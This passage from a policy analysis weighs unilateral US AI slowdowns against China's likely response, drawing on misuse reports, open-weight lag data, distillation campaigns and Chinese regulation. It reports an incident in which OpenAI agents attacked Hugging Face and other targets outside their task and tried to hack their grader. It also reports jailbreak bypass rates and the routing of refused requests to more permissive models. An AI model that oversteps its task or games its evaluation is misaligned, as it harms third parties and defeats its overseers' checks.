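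The group therefore thinks the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The group also expects the lead to be worth less if companies race. American developers can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after the Americans build one. Slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave the Americans further ahead when it matters. But this depends on the security work succeeding, and a slowdown without it would use up the lead for much less benefit.

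Others disagree about how secure the lead is. *America First* describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model, and notes that the supposed need for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake it. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes that China merely follows. It lists electric vehicles, solar panels and 5G among the industries where China leads, and stresses how quickly the Communist Party can redirect money towards a strategic opportunity. If the Party saw an American pause as such an opportunity, k could rise sharply, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year would be too long.

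By the paper's own estimates, domestic action gains "at most a year or so", whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades. Domestic rules may still be worth adopting before an agreement, because they could encourage other countries to act. Sunstein thinks this is probably true of climate policy, where a government might instead hold back domestic rules to make a treaty more likely, though he admits that he hasn't made the full case.

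The group's own figures allow a rough comparison between racing and slowing down alone. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 10%, and treat total catastrophe and AI takeover as equally bad. If the United States races whenever there is no agreement, the overall risk is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 75%, or 69%. If it slows down alone instead, the overall risk is 37.5%. Holding back domestic rules would be the better choice only if it raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than 62%.

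That result depends heavily on the drop from 75% to 40%. If slowing down alone reduced the risk only to 70%, holding back would be better once it raised the chance of an agreement above 17.5%.

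## How far malicious actors depend on developers who comply

Safety rules can lower the risk from malicious actors mainly if those actors use models made by developers who comply. Most of the evidence comes from companies that caught people misusing their models and from tests of how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best commercial ones.

### Misuse that companies have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said the Chinese state sponsored the group. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) puts the number of targets at about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions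 and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

The group could have used a Chinese open-weight model, which would have left no records with an American company. It presumably chose Claude because Claude was better at the job. But Anthropic's safeguards failed at first, and its ban came too late for some victims.

A year later, criminals and lone operators worked in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, suspected Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole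 over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and demanded a ransom.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Propagandists seem to have gained less. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently without the local staff knowing, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets,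 but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

Much of the AI help in influence campaigns is clerical. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to format data and polish work reports. OpenAI had linked these accounts to China in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

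Google has reported a similar range of misuse. In November 2025, it said that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use AI for tasks ranging from choosing targets to stealing data (Google, 2025). The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains for attackers in late 2025. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

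### Misuse that companies can't see

A company can only detect misuse of its own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware won't appear in companies' misuse reports, so those reports can't show what share of malicious users depend on commercial models.

The 832 malicious accounts Anthropic caught are consistent with very different total numbers of malicious users. If half of all malicious users were on Claude and Anthropic caught 90% of them, there would be about 1,850 in all. If only a tenth were on Claude and Anthropic caught half of those, there would be about 16,600, and Anthropic would be unable to detect the nine in ten who were not on Claude. Google faces the same limit. Its Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that nothing directly stops attackers from developing their own AI tools, and it monitors the criminal market for them instead.

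Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its September selection as the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A fall in reported misuse would be hard to interpret, because attackers might have given up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

Some malicious actors move to other developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within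 days, and when Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to other companies' more permissive models.

Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, used only Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic concluded that the filters on its stronger models had pushed the researcher towards the weaker ones, and that these gave mainly clerical help. Only one misuse case in its September report, a case of distillation, involved its strongest models. Effective safeguards could explain this, but so could a failure to detect other misuse of those models.

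All these users went to some trouble to reach American models, so they must have valued those models. Many of them will switch to a competitor if only one company has strict safeguards, but they would be left with whatever models they could download if every frontier company had equally strict ones.

### The lag of open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the *lag* between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and outsiders having it. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a public commercial model first matched its score on a general index of ability to when the open-weight model became available. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, and two to six months for several other flagship models.

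The 64-day figure is the shortest wait, and many abilities take longer to reach outsiders. If a commercial model gained an ability the day after Kimi's release, people who rely on open weights would have to wait for the next strong release to get it. By 3 December, Kimi's score was 93 days old, and the lag will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The companies may also have had private models with these scores long before they released the public ones, which would make the true lag longer.

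Other estimates of general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lag.

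It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can finish. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time for the leading models is right, open models aren't catching up at all.

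For misuse, hacking ability matters more than general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), got as far as a commercial model released almost seven months earlier. On shorter tasks it was four months behind. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model four months older.

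A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability. In May, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong general model that scored only 32.2% in British and American government hacking tests, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

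The next Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking because the company had trained it specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argued that smaller security teams should have such tools too.

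Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the exact percentages matter little once users can retrain their own copies of GLM-5.3.

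They also wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Both findings can be right, since a model can have the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview without being as good at it.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks privately run models matter more to criminals than the restricted ones that make the news. He has a good point about secrecy, but running the best open models privately isn't easy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model with roughly three trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals would have to rent data-centre machines,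 so they would still depend on a company that a government may be able to regulate.

### What removing dangerous material did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers before publishing it. The Next Web reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

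The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack where every step has to work. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering. A model that is very good at reading and writing software can probably work out much of what the missing documents would have taught it.

AISI then tested the published Kimi model on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a closely restricted model that Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights became public. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack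 cost about $42.

Moonshot deserves some credit for lowering its model's score when no American rule could have forced it to. But a law requiring only this kind of filtering would not have kept a highly capable hacking model from the public. Filtering might work better for biology, where a model can't discover a laboratory technique by writing and running code, but Kimi's hacking scores don't test that.

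### Distillation and theft

Open-weight developers may themselves depend on the companies they compete with. Anthropic's September report attributes large, covert distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies. For five of them, it gives the number of exchanges, each consisting of one request to Claude and its response.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
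| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns lasted the full three months. The counts also include different activities. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

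In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation greatly improved the copy's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It could also pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. The original model's safeguards did not carry over to the copy.

But these campaigns can't replace ordinary training. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be about 0.3 trillion tokens, less than 1% of the 35 trillion that a large model might learn from. A company still needs its own chips, engineers and base model. Distillation seems to help most in the later stages of training, where a few good examples of careful reasoning improve a model as much as a lot of ordinary text.

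Anthropic's counts don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would be without Claude. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied material and compare the results. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to portray its competitors as copying its work. Chinese developers do depend on American work, but nobody outside these companies has measured how much, and the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up if American work stopped depends on that amount.

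Zhipu's behaviour is better evidence that safeguards can slow copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 still became a capable hacking model, so one company's strong safeguards were not enough to prevent this.

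Some people were also using American models without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek did something similar, including with requests from a technician working with data from a Russian defence agency. So at least some people who seemed to have a Chinese supplier relied on a company that American rules can reach.

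There is much less public evidence that outsiders steal weights. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* quotes Google as saying it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups, although private companies and researchers often tried to copy the models through their outputs. This is only weakly reassuring, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might prefer not to announce the loss. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

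### What a few months are worth

Defenders can use the lag to prepare if they get the new model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it voluntarily restricted access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights appeared four to five months after the announcement.

Once a model's weights are public, the cost of using it limits how many attacks a criminal can afford. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applies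 to a task that costs $1,000 today, its cost after t years is

cost = $1,000 × 13^(−t).

| Time from now | Cost of the task | Attempts for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | 10 |
| 4 months | about $425 | 24 |
| 7 months | about $224 | 45 |
| 1 year | about $77 | 130 |
| 2 years | about $6 | 1,690 |

At this rate the cost halves roughly every three months. A well-funded intelligence service could pay $1,000 today, so cheaper computing changes little for it. The falling cost matters more to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small businesses, none of which would pay a large ransom.

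AISI's prices suggest that a 13-fold yearly fall in cost is realistic for hacking, though they vary a lot. A task that cost $15.17 with one of Anthropic's models cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, a model of similar ability released four months later. The formula predicts about $6.45. With DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the cost of comparable work fell from $12.50 to $0.28 in five months, a drop that would take about 18 months at the predicted rate. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect the cost of the computing. Any particular attack also stops working once people install the fix, so the table applies to new tasks of similar difficulty.

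This price covers running a model but not training it. Training the model that used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $146 million, before salaries and failed experiments, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Nobody has to pay this to use published weights. But until someone publishes or leaks a suitable model, a criminal with $1,000 can buy the ability only from a company that might refuse. A rule that delays publication therefore protects people from poorer attackers until another developer publishes an equivalent model.

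### Which outsiders depend on compliant developers

Criminals and hired hackers who want the newest AI abilities depend heavily on developers who comply. They can't afford to train a frontier model, and nobody releases a comparable one for free until months later. If safeguards held at all the leading companies, these users would wait about four to seven months for comparable hacking ability, based on AISI's July estimate. The same is true of state hackers whose own government has no better model to give them.

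Malicious actors who need only ordinary AI capability depend little on developers who comply. An influence campaign needs fluent text and an audience, and published models already supply the text. No future rule can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro from people who have copies. A ban on open weights only in the United States would do little to limit the best available open model. Raschka found that the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi. The ban might still help if Chinese developers build on what American companies publish.

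Chinese developers depend on American models to some extent, since they would hardly send Claude tens of millions of requests if copying it didn't help them. But they can also train capable models themselves, and without a controlled comparison nobody can tell whether cutting off the copying would delay them by weeks or by a year.

It is not known how far secret state programmes depend on developers who comply. A military user who unwittingly reaches Claude through Kimi reveals something about office work in that military but very little about what its classified laboratories can build. The hacking estimates also cannot settle how far a would-be biological attacker depends on commercial models. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were mostly researchers backed by institutions and laboratories. A terrorist without either might need much more help from a model, or might fail even with it.

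## Whether one country's restraint changes what its rivals do

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. Their government could use the slowdown to race ahead, carry on with its existing plans, or slow down too.

How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and works at a fraction f of its normal speed for T months, while its rival works at speed g, where 1 is normal. The lead afterwards is

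L + (f − g)T.

The table assumes a six-month lead, the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate, and a slowdown lasting a year.

| Rival's response | Leader at 90% speed | Leader at 50% speed |
|---|---|---|
| Races, working 25% faster than before | 1.8 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| Carries on unchanged | 4.8 months ahead | Level |
| Carries on, but slows half as much as the leader because it has less to copy | 5.4 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
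| Follows, slowing as much as the leader | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

With these numbers, the leader can safely slow down a little whatever the rival does, but it can safely slow down a lot only if the rival also slows down or relies heavily on copying the leader.

If the United States slowed its AI development, China's speed alone wouldn't show whether it was racing or following, because having less American work to copy would slow it down anyway. Its effort would be better evidence. If China were racing in response, its spending, chip purchases and large training runs should rise above their earlier trend soon after the American slowdown. If it were following, its government should adopt new limits on development, and the evidence would be stronger if officials linked those limits to the American slowdown.

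No country has yet slowed its frontier developers for long enough to show whether its rivals would respond. The nearest case is the American government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). But these restrictions covered the release of finished models, so they gave Beijing little reason to think that American research had slowed.

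### China's rules on companies

China began regulating AI before the United States did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or news stories people see, took effect in March 2022. Rules on synthetic images, video and voices followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Since September 2025, China has also required companies to put visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden labels in the files.

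A company whose service could influence public opinion must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also needs a security assessment to offer a generative model to the public. Officials usually test the model themselves before the regulator adds it to a public list, so the filing works much like a licence.

A 2024 technical standard requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

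These pass rates may be high enough to keep most political criticism out of a chatbot, but they would be far too low for biological weapons. If a model wrongly answers 5% of forbidden questions, and each rewording of a question is an independent try, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting an answer. The standard recommends that companies watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no tests for these behaviors.

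The generative AI rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, such as those used for internal research. The rules don't limit how capable a model can be. Zhipu and Moonshot both work under this system, and it didn't stop them from publishing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are good at hacking.

China's official guidance addresses catastrophic AI risk more fully than its binding rules do. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the risk of AI helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, but it carries no penalties. Beijing released another update a year later, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for "accelerating the establishment" of a system to manage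 AI security risks, which suggests he doesn't think China has an adequate one yet.

The newest measure is China's draft export control, proposed on 16 October 2026. It would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

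The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. If developers need even a simplified licence to publish new weights, Chinese officials could stop a dangerous release, which would reduce catastrophic risk more than most of the content rules do. But the draft also resembles American export controls, and a government could use it mainly to keep valuable technology at home. It is the clearest sign so far of China imitating an American AI policy, but that policy is a tool of competition.

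### Two readings of the same rules

Madeline Carr, who studies the politics of cybersecurity at University College London, argues in her Eco-Business article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* that China's already extensive framework challenges the idea that global governance must begin with rules from the United States and its allies. She is right that anyone who opposes American rules because China has none is mistaken. China has required assessments before public release since 2023, while American assessments are still voluntary.

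Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's international work on AI governance as a competitor's effort to write the rules of the market. China has proposed a series of international plans since 2023, and in May 2026 its vice minister of science and technology promoted its role in UN frameworks for AI. Developing countries have responded well to its talk of inclusiveness. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if these countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

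They also argue that China has so far treated model safety primarily as a matter of protecting the regime. They cite, among other examples, a government think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims. They concede that China's engagement may be mostly for show, but think China will gain influence anyway if the United States stays away. They want Washington to help write international rules, so even this hawkish reading isn't a case against having them.

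Carr is more persuasive on how much China regulates, while Wong and Fedasiuk are more persuasive on why. The Chinese government wanted control over what its citizens read, so it accepted some burden on its developers without waiting for American rules. This evidence suggests that China regulates when doing so suits its own government, which fits the prediction that it would carry on unchanged better than it fits the other two. China could still decide that limits on hacking or biological capability suit it, since a Chinese model that helps someone start a pandemic would endanger China as well.

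### The call for tools to slow down

The American debate changed on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they accepted much of the argument that one-sided restraint backfires and asked for a way to avoid that problem.

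Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. That helped it attract people who disagreed about how urgent the danger was. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed. According to early figures that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore better evidence of concern among senior researchers than of a consensus among employees.

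Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also discussing the "need" to slow down. But no company felt able to stop alone. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with, since other countries would follow them.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

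On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later came Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
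2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law might otherwise forbid such coordination.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed about pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Mok doesn't doubt that the concern was real but points out that all of them also had large financial and political interests at stake. Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Anthropic's unilateral step therefore drew at least a promise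 from its closest competitor, though the step was a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop their own successors would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the potential destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

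In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

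He also said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models show the relevant faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei now thinks that racing is more dangerous and that extra time is more useful, but neither reason is about China, and he offers no new evidence that China would slow down if America did. His view on chips has hardly changed. In January he had written that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and in September he still wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from it. He had never proposed that America stop. His idea of pacing is to give companies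 enough time to make models safe, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard also asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. This is a good question, because an American sprint could provoke a race, as a pause might.

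Beijing was hostile to the essay. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw it as proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan also quotes Chinese researchers. One objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Another noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

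The foreign ministry was milder and said all parties should work together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

These replies show that China rejected a slowdown combined with chip controls, but not how it would respond to a slowdown without them or to one that Washington had already begun. Beijing was also answering a company executive whose own president disagreed with him, so it had no actual restraint to respond to. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That doesn't rule out China accepting a pause negotiated by the two governments.

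Some Chinese engineers reason as Amodei did in January. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. Liu wrote that if he held back, other companies' models would still develop and end his career. He also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly. His post is only one person's view, but it suggests that American talk of staying ahead makes restraint harder to accept for the people who would have to practise it.

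Two weeks after the essay, Xi Jinping visited the United States. Amodei later praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. So the two governments could agree on something narrow while their officials were still accusing each other. But a hotline doesn't slow anyone's AI development, and the White House Accord, signed later that month, was a voluntary commitment by American companies only.

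### Pressure, and a slowdown by one company

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses. On this view, restraint alone wouldn't make China follow, because China could wait for America to lose its lead. But such a threat would confirm what the Global Times had written about containment. The threat could work only if Beijing believed the pressure would stop once it agreed.

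Anthropic then acted before any such deal. It paused general releases on 30 November and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait delayed each generation of models by its full length, the delay over two generations would total four to six months, close to the whole American lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

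Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to people who worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That argument holds even if China doesn't follow, provided the slowdown is small compared with the lead, as in the middle column of the table above. By early December nobody could tell whether Chinese developers had responded to Anthropic's delay, and six weeks at a single company may be too little for anyone to detect a response.

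### Whether domestic rules have spread before

Sunstein suggested that domestic rules might encourage other countries to act. The best-known supporting example is CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned them from most aerosol sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community, whose chemical companies competed with American ones, only froze its production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30%. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, was signed in 1987, nine years after the American ban.

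So allies followed early, while the main commercial rival mostly carried on as before. By 1987 scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, the largest American producer had come to support international limits, and Congress was considering trade restrictions on countries that didn't act. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected that American companies already had substitutes and wanted to take their markets. Beijing has much the same suspicion of Anthropic.

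The ban still helped, since it showed that an economy could do without CFC sprays and gave American companies a reason to want the same rules abroad. The United States also had good reason to act alone. Sunstein's 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* cites official estimates that cutting CFCs would bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. If the rest of the world took part, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. No comparable estimate exists for slowing AI, and frontier models have no cheap substitute, whereas manufacturers could simply put a different gas in spray cans.

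European data-protection law spread in another way. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. It also lets personal data flow freely to other countries only if the EU judges their protection adequate. Many companies found it easier to adopt one policy everywhere, and governments that wanted easy data transfers had a reason to copy the law. Japan strengthened its protections to win the EU's approval, and Brazil passed a similar statute. By early 2023 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data-privacy laws, though many of these laws predated the regulation and some countries would surely have legislated without it.

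Rivals' responses to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are more informative than the number of countries that copied it. The United States, home to the most powerful technology companies, still has no general federal privacy law. China passed one in 2021 that borrows heavily from the GDPR, including its reach over foreign companies, and sets a higher maximum fine, at 5% of a year's turnover instead of 4%. China was willing to copy rules that restrict companies as long as they didn't constrain the government, and its law leaves state bodies broad powers to collect data.

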